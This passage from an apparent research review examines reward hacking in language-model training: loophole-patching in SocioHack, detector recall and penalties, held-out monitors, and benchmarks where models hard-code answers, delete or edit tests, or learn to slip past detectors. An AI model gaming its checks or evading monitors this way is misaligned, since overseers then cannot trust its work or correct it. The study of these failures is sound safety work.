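The level of 1.92 rewards per step is also specific to the experiment that produced it. Prime Intellect rewarded a model for using a particular word in stories about an ancient forest. "Tuesday" appeared in 0.16% of stories before training, which is about 0.2 rewards per step in batches of 128. By step 100 its share had reached 48% and was still rising. "Midnight", which started at 1.56%, reached half of the stories in 18 steps. The company concludes that rare exploits take longer to learn but are not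 safe. Its learning rate was 100 times that of Lyu and colleagues, and a bonus word is easier to reinforce than an exploit that replaces the answer, so the two thresholds are not directly comparable. Developers would have to establish a safe level for their own set-up, if one exists.

They would also have to measure rare exploits accurately. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* tried to do this without enormous samples. It started a model's reasoning with text that leads towards an exploit, counted how often the exploit followed, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. Early in training, the estimates were between a few hundred and 100,000 times too low. Their upward trend did identify which exploits would later become common, but the task was easy because it mostly involved distinguishing a model fine-tuned on exploits from models that were not.

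The method failed early on because it looked for deliberate cheating. At one early checkpoint, 62.5% of the exploits followed reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass", apparently because the model had written exploitative code by accident. The model was trained with fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, but GRPO would reward an accidental exploit just as much as a deliberate one. Developers who measure propensity therefore need to examine what the code does as well as the reasoning before it.

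## What happens when every discovered exploit is patched

Each masking run by Lyu and colleagues blocked one exploit and left the others open. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), by researchers from King's College London, Fudan University and the Alan Turing Institute, describes a loop that adds a patch for every successful exploit while the policy keeps training. The experiment uses SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems, where the exploits are loopholes in written regulations rather than in code.

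### The loop and its reward rule

The researchers based 32 of the environments on real regulations with loopholes that authorities later closed. They gave the policy the old rules and kept the later amendments as an answer key. The other 40 environments are 20 invented institutions with planted loopholes and 20 versions of the same institutions set in fictional worlds.

The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, receives the regulation, a role, a task, the scoring rubric and the current list of patches. In one environment it plans for an air traveller, who earns one point for every dollar saved on the fare and 50 points for arriving. The policy only writes a plan in prose. Another language model, Gemini-3-flash, simulates the result by matching the plan to a list of possible actions, working out their consequences and computing a score. The policy does not receive that list or the rules that determine the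 consequences.

Each round has six steps:

1. The policy writes six plans.
2. A plan that violates a patch, or that is malformed, gets a reward of 0.
3. Any other plan gets 1 if its score beats the best from earlier rounds, and 0.5 if it does not.
4. These valid plans also get a bonus between 0 and 1 for their rank within the round.
5. Each plan's advantage is its reward minus the average of the six. (This variant of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation.)
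6. Gemini-3-flash turns each successful loophole into a written patch, which the policy sees in the next round's prompt.

Suppose the best earlier score is 300, two of the six plans violate a patch, and the ranks of the other four are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Plan | Score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates a patch (two plans) | – | 0 | −0.83 |
| Valid | 120 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | −0.33 |
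| Valid | 200 | 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 | 0 |
| Valid | 320 | 1 + 0.67 = 1.67 | +0.83 |
| Valid | 340 | 1 + 1 = 2 | +1.17 |

A plan that violates a patch always ranks below every valid plan. This avoids the problem of a penalized exploit still having the highest reward in its group. But the bonus depends on rank, not points, so training keeps reinforcing the best valid plan however few points it earns. Even if all the valid plans score far below the record, the best still gets 1.5 and the worst 0.5.

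### Loopholes found with and without training

In the standard runs of ten rounds, or 60 plans per environment, the trained policy found 61% of the historical loopholes. Four other open models found between 46% and 52% under the same training.

The researchers also ran three searches that used the same number of plans but left the model's weights unchanged. The first sampled all 60 plans in a single pass, without being given any patches. The second prompted the model repeatedly with the growing list of patches. The third was an evolutionary search, in which a language model combined and altered the best plans so far. The table gives the share of historical loopholes that each method found.

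| Method | With its first strategy | With all its strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling in one pass | 34% | 54% |
| Repeated prompting | 32% | 43% |
| Evolutionary search | 43% | 53% |
| Reinforcement learning | 44% | 61% |

Training found the most loopholes, but much of its lead over one-pass sampling was already present at the first strategy, when the policy had received few or no updates. After that, training gained 17 points and one-pass sampling gained 20. Training looks better against repeated prompting, which also had to get past the patches and gained only 11 points. Training could also find loopholes that scored much higher. In a social-media environment, the best score from repeated prompting was 720, and training reached about 25 times that.

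In the airline environment, repeated prompting settled on hidden-city ticketing, in which a traveller books a cheap ticket with a stopover at the real destination and skips the last flight. Later rounds mostly produced narrower versions of this trick for particular pairs of cities. One of the trained policy's plans combined hidden-city ticketing with tricks involving fuel surcharges and luggage, and matched nine of the ten real amendments. In this example, only the search without training kept to close variants, as Yudkowsky's argument predicts.

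Training did not lead in the other environments. It found 52% of the planted loopholes in both the invented institutions and the fictional worlds. Evolutionary search did about as well in the institutions, and one-pass sampling found 61% in the fictional worlds. The researchers argue that these environments center on a planted loophole, so a longer search has little left to find.

Results may also have been better on real regulations because Qwen3 had already read about them. In an environment based on American drug patents, the patches followed the order of the real reforms. They began with a limit on repeated 30-month delays to generic drugs, enacted in 2003, then restricted settlements that delay generic competition, which a court decision addressed in 2013. Later patches resembled bills that had not become law by 2026. The researchers present this as a sign that training can anticipate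 reforms, but all these reforms and proposals were public.

### Larger deductions for bad outcomes

The scoring rubrics include deductions, such as 10 points for removed content and 100 for a suspended account in the social-media environment. The researchers multiplied all deductions by a weight of 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 or 20 and repeated the training on the historical environments. Higher weights delayed the first successful loophole but barely changed how many the policy eventually found. Even at a weight of 20, it found most of the historical loopholes. Higher weights had a larger effect where the policy acted for an institution, such as an insurer, than where it acted for an individual.

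This weight differs from the penalty P in the break-even formula, which applies to flagged exploits. Violating a patch earned zero at every weight. The deductions apply only when the simulator determines that a plan leads to a bad outcome, so a loophole that avoids such outcomes incurs no deduction at any weight.

The ranking also limits the effect of a larger deduction. Suppose one plan gains 500 points but gets an account suspended, while another gains 300 safely. At the normal weight, the suspension deducts 100 points, so the risky plan wins 400 to 300. At a weight of 5, the risky plan scores 0 and ranks below the safe one. At a weight of 20, it scores −1,500, but its rank and reward are the same as at a weight of 5.

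The sweep is therefore compatible with Jiang and colleagues' finding that penalty size mattered a great deal, because their penalty directly reduced the reward for cheating.

### One hundred rounds of patching

To find out whether patching would eventually use up the loopholes, the researchers extended training to 100 rounds in five historical environments.

| Environment | Loopholes found | Patches added | Round of the best score | Pass rate in the last round |
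|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal purchasing rules | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* reports that the policy found 219 loopholes in total, with new ones accumulating through all 100 rounds. The best scores came much earlier. In the airline environment, no later plan beat one from the first round, before any training. Scores peaked within 12 rounds in three environments, but not until round 50 under the purchasing rules.

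A developer needs both results to judge whether continued patching is worthwhile. Because the count kept growing, patches alone may never eliminate the loopholes, but the early peaks suggest that later ones were often less profitable. SocioHack does not separately measure what an honest plan would earn, so it cannot show when honest work would become the better option.

Patching exploits might reduce profits less in coding, where any program that passes the tests usually earns the same reward. Rewarding GPU kernels for speed is closer to SocioHack, because some exploits can earn more than others.

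The pass rates in the last round also make the result harder to interpret. They probably measure the share of plans that satisfied the patches, so 17% would be one plan in six. At 0%, all six plans would have failed, leaving every reward at zero and the policy with nothing to learn from the round. Six plans are a small sample, but by then the patches may have made it hard for any plan to pass, either because few loopholes remained or because the patches had also ruled out honest plans.

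The count may also include repeats. In their other measurements, the researchers treated two strategies as duplicates only if their texts were very similar. If they did the same here, one loophole described in different words could count several times.

### Patches to the wording and patches to the mechanism

The researchers think exploitation persisted because many patches addressed the visible form of a loophole rather than the mechanism that made it rewarding. In the drug-patent and credit-card environments, later plans kept the underlying exploit and adapted it to the wording of the patches. A language model graded the patches as enforceable and narrowly targeted but only moderately effective against the wider family of exploits.

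Invented fares in the airline environment can illustrate the difference. Suppose a one-way flight from New York to Charlotte costs $300, but a ticket to Los Angeles with a change in Charlotte costs $180. A traveller who leaves the airport in Charlotte saves $120 and earns 120 points. A patch to the wording might forbid booking a ticket beyond the traveller's destination. If a return ticket to Charlotte costs $200, the traveller can buy that instead, skip the flight back and earn 100 points. A further patch could forbid unused return flights, but the search for other tricks would continue.

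Both tricks work because the fare depends on the flights the traveller books, not the ones they take. A patch to the mechanism would change how the environment awards points, for example by calculating the saving as if the traveller had paid the normal fare for each flight taken, which here is $300. Both tricks would then save nothing, and the rule would not have to mention either of them. In coding, restoring the original test files before grading is a patch of this kind.

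However, patching the mechanism blocks only the exploits that rely on it. The new calculation would not stop a traveller from manipulating fuel surcharges, for example. Patching the mechanism also requires the designer to understand why an exploit works, which takes more effort than forbidding the latest one.

The kinds of loophole each search found are consistent with this diagnosis. A language model sorted the strategies into ten categories, one of which was threshold evasion, such as staying just inside a numerical limit. Threshold evasion made up half of the labels for the trained policy and for repeated prompting, but only a third for one-pass sampling, which faced no patches. The patches may therefore have pushed the search towards strategies they only just allowed. Evolutionary search does not fit this pattern, since it also faced patches and only a quarter of its labels were threshold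 evasion.

### Defences that leave the reward unchanged

The researchers also tried to suppress the search by changing the training method. They tested this in three environments, which covered executives' share sales, international tax and bankruptcy. Ordinary training found an average of 70% of the historical loopholes in these environments.

Making the policy's sampling much less random reduced the average from 70% to 57%, the best result of any defence. The other defences were a penalty for moving away from the original model, an adjustment that encourages varied output, and a reset of the trained weights every three steps. With these, the average was between 63% and 73%, depending on the setting. If each environment has ten historical amendments, as the reported figures suggest, even the best result is a difference of only four loopholes out of 30. Results for the share-sale environment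 varied between 30% and 60% with no clear pattern.

These defences were unlikely to help much. One-pass sampling had already found 54% of the historical loopholes without training, so keeping the policy close to its starting point could not remove most of them. The defences also left the reward for exploiting a loophole unchanged.

Asking the policy to criticise its own strategies did not work well either. It flagged only 37% of the loopholes on average, and mostly missed those that relied on ambiguous procedures or on interactions between institutions. The researchers caution that these results apply to their set-up and do not show that every defence would fail. They did not test formal checks of the rules, review by human experts or monitoring after deployment.

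### How far the result applies to coding detectors

A coding exploit has to work when the tests run, but a SocioHack plan only has to score well in a simulator. One airline plan from the evolutionary search relied on "micro-entropy pulses" and other invented technology to avoid detection, and the researchers note that such inventions could still earn competitive rewards from the simulator. Some of the loopholes in the long runs may therefore be faults in the simulator, not in the regulations.

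The judge that matched strategies to historical amendments also made mistakes. The paper gives two values of Cohen's kappa for the judge's agreement with human annotators, 0.55 (moderate) and 0.86 (almost perfect), where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the check that produced the lower value, two annotators agreed with each other on 83 of 100 pairs. The judge reported a match for 36 of these, and the annotators rejected 12 of those matches.

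Some of the false matches were plans that complied with a rule. For example, a patch to a data-protection environment banned pre-ticked consent boxes, and the judge counted a later plan that removed such boxes as exploiting the loophole. The researchers argue that such matches do not inflate the share of historical loopholes found, because an earlier plan had usually exploited the same loophole. They could still inflate a count of loopholes over 100 rounds. The researchers also acknowledge that most of the strategies that matched no historical amendment were compliant behaviour that happened to score points, not real exploits.

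Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was not surprised that trained models scored well. In *Import AI 460*, Clark (2026) described the tasks as essentially tests of capability with some moral ambiguity added. Models had to earn as many points as possible under the written rules, and a plan that did so by defeating the rules' purpose was still a good answer. SocioHack is therefore better evidence of what a search can find than of whether a coding model would cheat on a task it could do honestly.

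The patches also differ from the usual exploit detector. The policy could read every patch before it wrote its next plan, which made it easier to comply with the wording, whereas a coding policy usually has to learn what a detector flags from its rewards. A language model wrote the patches, and no expert examined why a loophole was rewarded. A team that maintains coding detectors can investigate the cause and then run the exploit against the repaired environment, but a regulation that exists only in a prompt can't be tested this way.

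Still, patches in coding tasks can have the same weaknesses. AutoTriton's patch checked the code's wording by requiring a kernel marker, and many of Rajan's machine-written tests were faulty.

The researchers regard SocioHack as evidence for a mechanism, not as a measure of real-world damage. They tested only open-weight models and no tool-using agents, so the experiment did not include a policy like the one in the Qwen case, which fetched fixes over the network.

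Xiaomi's hack agent, by contrast, stopped finding exploits, perhaps because Xiaomi had repaired the environments instead of only listing forbidden actions. But two other differences may also explain the result: SocioHack's policy learned from its successes as it searched, and it worked in a less precisely defined domain. Every patch in SocioHack's loop was a written rule, so the experiment doesn't show whether repairing the reward would have ended the search.

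## How fast a detector loses coverage

A detector that works when developers add it may catch a smaller share of hacks later, because the policy keeps changing. To measure this loss, developers need to know the share it caught at the start, and even that is hard to establish.

### Coverage at one moment

The TRACE benchmark by Deshpande and colleagues contains 517 synthetic transcripts of coding sessions, 268 with a hack and 249 without. The top F1 score, averaged over hacked and honest transcripts, is 63%, which very different detectors could achieve. On this mix, a detector would score 63% if it caught 35% of hacks and never raised a false alarm, or if it caught 63% of hacks and flagged 37% of honest transcripts. In training, the first detector would miss about two thirds of hacks, and the second would penalise more than a third of honest work.

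GPT-5.2 scored 63% when it compared several transcripts at once and 45% when it saw only one. Claude Opus 4.5, which had written the transcripts, never flagged an honest one shown on its own but missed most of the hacks.

Two other TRACE results suggest how coverage could fall while a detector stays the same. Models identified hacks that manipulate tests much more reliably than hacks that depend on context, such as using leaked information or misusing tools. A policy that moved from test manipulation to context-dependent hacks would be harder to catch. Models also did worse when hacked transcripts made up a larger share of the group, so a judge that compares responses may become less reliable as an exploit spreads.

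Gabor and colleagues compared three kinds of detector on runs by Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. Each agent attempted 154 hard contest problems in a folder where it could edit the tests. All but one of the confirmed hacks were hard-coded answers, which a check for edited test files cannot find. That check flagged only Gemini's runs, mostly because the agent had deleted the test script after its correct solution passed.

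Hidden tests were more useful. Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were hacks, three were heuristics that handled only some inputs, and four were honest solutions that were too slow or missed an edge case. However, a few incomplete heuristics also passed the hidden tests.

GPT-5, as a judge, missed 2 of 12 hacks and wrongly flagged about 1% of the other solutions. Both misses involved a problem with a faulty test. With so few hacks, this result is compatible with a true recall of about 52% to 98%. The measured recall may also be too high, because reviewers only spot-checked the solutions that no detector had flagged. Gabor and colleagues think hacks are probably easier to detect in contest problems than in large codebases.

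*FrogNano* used deliberately broad rules and had language-model judges review the flagged runs. The rules flagged 546 of 2,499 evaluation runs, and the judges confirmed 31 of these as hacks. If the judges were right, the rules flagged about 21% of honest runs. That false alarm rate would be high for a penalty, but the rules were not part of the reward, and false alarms do little harm when a judge reviews every flag.

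The judges saw only the runs that a rule flagged, so the recall of the rules is unknown. The developers could have estimated it by having the judges read a random sample of, say, 300 of the 1,953 unflagged runs. If the judges had found no hacks in the sample, the unflagged runs would probably contain fewer than 20 in total, so recall would probably be at least 61%.

The count of confirmed hacks is uncertain. *FrogNano* gives their share as 2.5% in one place and 3.07% in another, but 31 of 2,499 is 1.2%. It also reports that no hack succeeded, although its worked example is a hack that the judge confirmed as effective.

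### Penalties and screening with imperfect detectors

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tracked detectors through training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on LeetCode programming problems. Each prompt named the function that would test the solution, and the model could replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. Passing the tests earned a reward of 3.0, and code that compiled earned another 0.5. The researchers could identify every hack by running the real tests separately.

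In an earlier version of the experiment, from December 2025, the researchers trained the model for 200 GRPO steps, with three runs per set-up. Before training, the model attempted the exploit in only 0.09% of responses. Without a detector, it began to hack after 80 to 100 steps, and by the end of training it hacked on 79% of test problems. The researchers then tried a penalty and screening, using detectors of different quality.

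| Detector | Result with a penalty | Result with screening |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Correct 90% of the time, with random errors | 15% hacking on average, from one failed run | Less effective than the penalty |
| Probe (a classifier on the model's activations) | 0% hacking | One run hacked |
| Language-model judge | Hacking largely suppressed | Two of three runs hacked |

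Penalties often worked even when the detector was imperfect. The probe was right about only 80% of responses during training, yet the penalty based on it stopped the hacking. The judge's accuracy was only about 50%, but it caught roughly 85–95% of hacks. Across set-ups, hacking rose above 20% in four runs with screening and one with a penalty.

As expected, screening was weaker because missed exploits kept their full reward. In one run, screening removed more than half of the responses, which gave the few missed hacks more influence on each update. Hacking still rose slowly under perfect screening, because the model kept trying to replace the tests in responses that did not count as successful hacks.

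However, penalties harmed honest learning more than screening did. At the same detector accuracy, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems. When the detector wrongly flags an honest response, screening only removes that response from the update, while a penalty trains the model to avoid it.

### Why 90% detection failed in one run

The penalised run that failed used a simulated detector with a recall of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 0.1. The penalty was 3.0, which cancelled the reward for passing. A caught exploit therefore earned 0.5 and a missed one 3.5, for an average of

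0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

An honest failure that compiled earned 0.5 unless the detector flagged it. The exploit was the better option on problems the model could not solve.

The break-even formula gives the penalty needed at other levels of honest skill. If the model solves a share s of its problems, honest work earns 0.5 + 3s on average, before accounting for false alarms.

| Share of problems solved honestly | Average honest reward before false alarms | Break-even penalty |
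|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 3.75 |
| 20% | 1.10 | 3.00 |
| 35% | 1.55 | 2.44 |

The model solved about 20% of the training problems at the start, so a penalty of 3.0 was right at the threshold. By the time hacking usually broke out, the model solved about 35%. Wong and colleagues calculate that honest work was then worth about 1.25 on average after accounting for false alarms, compared with 0.8 for the exploit. But that average includes problems that the model could solve easily, and the exploit was still worth more than honest work on any problem that the model solved less than 20% of the time.

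Chance also contributed. Around step 50, the detector missed a few exploits, which raised the average reward for hacking above that of the other responses, so training reinforced hacking. By about step 100, exploits made up 20% of responses, or roughly 50 per batch of 256, and their average reward had settled near 0.8.

The researchers suggested a penalty of 4.0, which would have reduced the exploit's average to −0.1. Honest work on an unsolvable problem would still have earned about 0.1 after accounting for false alarms. But the larger penalty would have punished honest responses flagged by mistake more heavily.

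This run failed because the penalty was too small for the hardest problems, not because the detector lost coverage. The detector's errors were random and its error rates were constant. A breakout of hacking is therefore not enough to show that a detector has lost coverage.

### The 16-point fall in accuracy

In the December 2025 runs that ended in hacking, detector accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from the start to the end of training. In the other runs, it fell slightly or rose modestly. The researchers cautioned that they had too few runs to conclude that the fall was related to the hacking or that the model had learned to avoid detection.

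Accuracy is also a poor measure of coverage. It is the share of all responses that a detector classifies correctly, so it changes with the number of hacks. Suppose that a detector's recall stays at 75% and its false alarm rate at 5%. When there are no hacks, it is right about 95% of responses. When four responses in five are hacks, its accuracy is

0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.79.

Accuracy has fallen by 16 points, though the detector still catches the same share of hacks. Accuracy will fall like this in any run that ends in hacking if the detector is better at passing honest work than at catching exploits. So the 16-point figure could reflect lost coverage, a larger share of hacks, or both.

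### Ten longer runs

The 2026 experiment used ten runs per set-up and extended training on the coding task to 400 steps. Its results were less favourable to penalties. With a simple penalty from a probe or a judge, most runs ended in hacking, and the trained models solved far fewer problems than models trained without the loophole.

Part of the difference may come from the probes' training data. The probe in the earlier experiment was trained on examples of hacking by the same kind of model, including this exploit. The standard probe in 2026 was trained on unrelated examples of deception and similar behaviour. Wong and colleagues measured its recall and false alarm rate on responses from the coding task at three thresholds. The last column below applies the break-even formula to those rates, assuming that the policy solves 35% of problems honestly.

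| Intended false alarm rate | Actual false alarm rate | Recall | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 13% | 16.0 |
| 5% | 9.6% | 51% | 4.7 |
| 10% | 39.7% | 88% | 4.0 |

A penalty of 3.0, equal to the reward for passing, is too small at all three thresholds, so the standard probe could have failed even if it had lost no coverage. The actual false alarm rates also show how badly a threshold can transfer from one dataset to another.

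But low initial coverage probably does not explain the whole failure. The researchers also simulated detectors with random errors. A detector that is right 70% of the time has a break-even penalty of about 4.9, close to the probe's 4.7 at the middle threshold. Yet the simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real detectors of equal or higher initial accuracy. During training, a policy can learn to exploit patterns in a real detector's mistakes, but it cannot learn to predict random errors. The researchers therefore recommend evaluating judges for robustness and error patterns as well as accuracy.

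The researchers also tried a probe trained on responses from three of their own hacking runs. Hacking did not break out when they repeated those runs with the new probe. The probe also suppressed hacking in seven runs that it had not learned from, but its scores there became less reliable, falling an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1 compared with scores based on the original model's activations. A detector can therefore become less reliable while hacking is still rare, and developers who watched only the hacking rate would not notice.

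Heavier penalties and lower thresholds suppressed hacking more effectively, as the formula predicts, but they also increased the risk that the policy would adapt to the detector instead of the task. When the penalty had twice the standard weight and rose with the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into mostly incorrect answers. Screening avoided the fall in probe scores, but some runs with screening still used hacks that the probe had missed from the start.

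### Other tasks and lower recall

Wong and colleagues trained a model to write short biographies with a reward that gave extra weight to detail, and the model learned to invent facts. A probe for invented facts caught 68% of hacked biographies in the labelled data but only about 30% of those written as hacking emerged in training. Its false alarm rate on the labelled data was 32%. If that rate held in training, the probe flagged honest biographies slightly more often than hacked ones, and no penalty on flagged biographies could have made hacking earn less reward than honest writing.

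The drop from 68% to 30% is one of the clearest published examples of a detector catching a smaller share of hacks in training than in a test. However, the two figures come from different sets of hacks and do not show how recall changed from step to step.

Detectors reduced hacking more when the researchers lowered detection thresholds, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used either a more capable judge or screening with a probe. In the biography task, the improved judge reduced hacking by 86 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, while the improved probe reduced it by only 9. In a medical task where the model could earn partial reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, both kinds of detector reduced hacking to the level seen in training without the loophole.

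Lowering the medical probe's threshold raised the share of hacks it caught in labelled data from 18% to 75%, but also raised the share of honest answers it wrongly flagged from 10% to 48%. With all the changes together, performance fell by only about one point, partly because screening discards a wrongly flagged answer instead of penalising it. Wong and colleagues stress that no intervention fully removed hacking without some loss of performance, and that monitoring does not replace careful environment design.

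*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tests a method that depends less on recall. Gradient routing confines what the model learns from flagged responses to a part of the network that developers can later remove. Across six environments, the researchers set recall at 100%, 50%, 25% and 10%. Gradient routing produced less hacking than a penalty at every level, and often reduced it substantially even at 10%, but it also often did worse on the intended task. Since the researchers fixed recall in advance, the experiment tests low coverage but not its gradual loss.

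### What a logged rate can hide

During real training, developers usually know only how many hacks their detector finds. Ignoring false alarms,

logged rate = true rate × recall.

A logged rate of 2% could mean that 2% of responses are hacks and the detector finds them all, or that 10% are hacks and it finds one in five. The same uncertainty applies to the logged rate below 2% in the MiMo-V2.6 runs.

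A falling logged rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose the true hack rate starts at 5% and the detector finds 80% of hacks, so the logged rate is 4%. Later, the logged rate falls to 2%. The table gives three possible explanations.

| What changed | True rate | Recall | Logged rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking halved | 2.5% | 80% | 2% |
| Recall halved | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| Hacking doubled and recall fell to a quarter | 10% | 20% | 2% |

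In the first case the penalty is working, and in the third the developers are losing control of the run, but the log is identical. A rise in the logged rate can also mislead. If a new rule raises recall from 40% to 80% while 5% of responses are hacks, the logged rate goes from 2% to 4% even though behaviour has not changed.

False alarms can also set a minimum for the measured hacking rate. A detector that flags 2% of honest responses will show a 2% hacking rate when there is no hacking. Reviewing the flagged responses removes this error, but to find the hacks that the detector missed, developers have to examine unflagged responses or use a different detector.

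### Detectors kept out of the reward

One option is to use some detectors for the penalty and keep others only for measurement. If a detector never affects the reward, training gives the policy no direct incentive to evade it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that penalising hacking visible in a model's written reasoning can fail to stop the hacking while making the reasoning less informative.

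The held-out detector can also be used to estimate the penalty detector's coverage. Suppose the held-out detector finds 100 confirmed hacks early in training, and the penalty detector flagged 90 of them. If the penalty detector flags only 45 out of 100 a few hundred steps later, its coverage has roughly halved. The estimate works best if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If both miss the same hacks, neither count includes them and coverage looks better than it is.

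Language-model judges appear to share many mistakes. In three runs, Wong and colleagues applied three other judges to responses from a policy trained against a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The Qwen judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The other judges' accuracy also fell, by 34%, 33% and 30%, although they had never affected the reward. With only three runs, the estimates are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the smallest fall is 12% to 48%.

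The held-out judges thus kept somewhat more of their accuracy, but they were far from independent. They all used the same prompt, which may have given them shared weaknesses. A judge would probably share fewer errors with hidden tests or random human review than with a second judge.

Keeping a detector out of the reward also has a drawback, because hacks that only it can find keep their full reward. Suppose two detectors with independent errors each catch 80% of hacks and flag 5% of honest work, so together they catch 96% and flag almost 10%. If an exploit earns 1 and honest work earns 0.2, the break-even penalty is 0.93 with both detectors and 1.07 with one, so reserving one for measurement makes little difference. If each detector catches only 30% of hacks, the break-even penalty rises from 1.9 to 3.2, and developers may need both detectors in the reward.

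A held-out detector can lose its independence even if its score never enters the reward. If developers use it to choose between checkpoints or decide which patches to add, they will tend to keep policies that score well on it. This pressure is much weaker than a penalty on every response, but it accumulates over many decisions. Developers could reserve a small random sample for human review and use the results only to check the detectors.

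### What it would take to measure a decay rate

A search found no published decay rate or half-life for exploit detectors. The available figures mostly compare the start of training with the end, or labelled data with hacks that emerged later. They show that coverage can fall within a few hundred steps, but not how quickly a typical detector loses it.

Measuring how fast a detector loses coverage would require labels that do not come from the detector. The coding environment of Wong and colleagues has such labels, because the real tests show whether each response is a hack. In most production environments, people would have to review random samples, including responses that no detector had flagged.

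Researchers would then have to report recall at regular intervals, separately from accuracy and the false alarm rate. This becomes difficult when a detector works well, because hacks become rare. Estimating a recall near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 hacks. If 1% of responses are hacks, that requires a random sample of about 9,600 responses, or 38 steps at the batch size Wong and colleagues used, and recall could change considerably over those steps.

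The experiment would also need control runs in which the detector scores responses without affecting the reward. A policy's exploits may change for reasons other than the penalty, for example because one that passes more often replaces the rest, and recall would then change in the control runs too. Only the extra loss of recall in the penalised runs would be due to the penalty. Each set-up would need several runs, because the order of the training problems can affect how early hacking starts.

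To decide when to update a detector, developers need to know when its recall will fall low enough for an exploit to earn more than honest work, after penalties. They cannot calculate this from the half-life alone, even if it is reliable. Suppose recall starts at 90% and halves every 100 steps, the false alarm rate stays at 5%, an exploit earns a reward of 1 and honest work earns 0.2. With a penalty of 1, the exploit earns more once recall falls below 85%, which happens after about 8 steps. With a penalty of 1.5 this takes about 63 steps, and with a penalty of 3 it takes about 151. A larger penalty delays this point unless it also makes recall fall faster, which the results on heavy penalties suggest it might.

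A constant half-life is also unlikely if coverage falls because one exploit replaces another. The detector in the earlier example catches every edited test file but no lookup tables. Suppose lookup tables make up 10% of hacks at first, and their number relative to edited test files doubles every 20 steps. Coverage falls from 90% to 82% after 20 steps and to 69% after 40. It takes about 69 steps to halve, but only another 30 to halve again. An estimate based on the first few audits would therefore greatly overstate how long the detector keeps its coverage.

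## Whether stronger models find more ways around a detector

How fast a detector loses coverage may also depend on how capable the policy is. The claim that stronger models are harder to police may mean that they can carry out more kinds of exploit, find an unblocked exploit sooner, or cheat more often. A wider range of exploits weakens a fixed detector because some of them will fall outside its rules, and a faster search brings the policy to those exploits sooner. More frequent cheating does not in itself weaken the detector. If one model edits the test file in 5% of its responses and a stronger one in 40%, a check on the file's hash catches every case from both.

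Most of the published evidence is about how often models cheat. Rogero's review of that evidence finds mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more often. Rogero writes for an institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, and holds that nobody has yet found a remedy that is robust to rapidly growing capabilities. A clear upward trend would have supported that position better, which makes the finding of mixed results somewhat more credible.

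### How often stronger models cheat

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks such as searching a large log file or training a small predictive model. The working folders contained natural shortcuts, including a metadata file that listed the answers. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Strength explains little of this range, since the correlation between task success and cheating across the 13 models is only about 0.26. For example, Opus 4.5 completed the most tasks (88.5%) with no recorded exploits, while OpenAI's o3 completed almost as many (87.9%) and cheated in 11.8% of cases.

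Training seems to matter more than model strength. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model, but V3 learned mainly from example responses and R1-Zero from reinforcement learning. V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Thaman cautions that their post-training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause.

The benchmark also depends on its own fixed detector, a set of rules applied to each run's log. Thaman read 50 unflagged runs and found no missed exploits, but that result is compatible with exploits in almost 6% of unflagged runs. A strong model that exploits subtly could therefore appear honest.

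*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the task descriptions, so that no model could pass honestly. It told the models to follow the descriptions and counted every pass as a cheat. On tasks from real software projects, more capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks that had one altered test. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7.

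The wording of the instructions could matter more than the choice of model. On contest problems with contradictory tests, a strict prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the software projects, letting GPT-5 stop and report a faulty task reduced its cheating rate from 54% to 9%. So a comparison between models under one prompt may not hold under another.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend. Their 30 tasks range from writing a small data parser to writing an operating-system kernel. The agent can see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combine those features. They measured hacking as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. Nearly all models did well on the visible tests. Models that ranked higher on a general-knowledge exam had smaller gaps because their programs passed more of the hidden tests.

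This gap can result from either cheating or poor engineering. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table, but other failures came from features that worked alone and could not share data. The trend is therefore good evidence that stronger models build better software, but weak evidence that they are less inclined to cheat.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, measured one type of cheating more directly in June 2026. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* compares scores on bug-fixing benchmarks before and after the company removed the version history and restricted internet access. The table gives pass rates on SWE-bench Multilingual at each model's highest reported effort setting.

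| Model | Standard set-up | Restricted set-up | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
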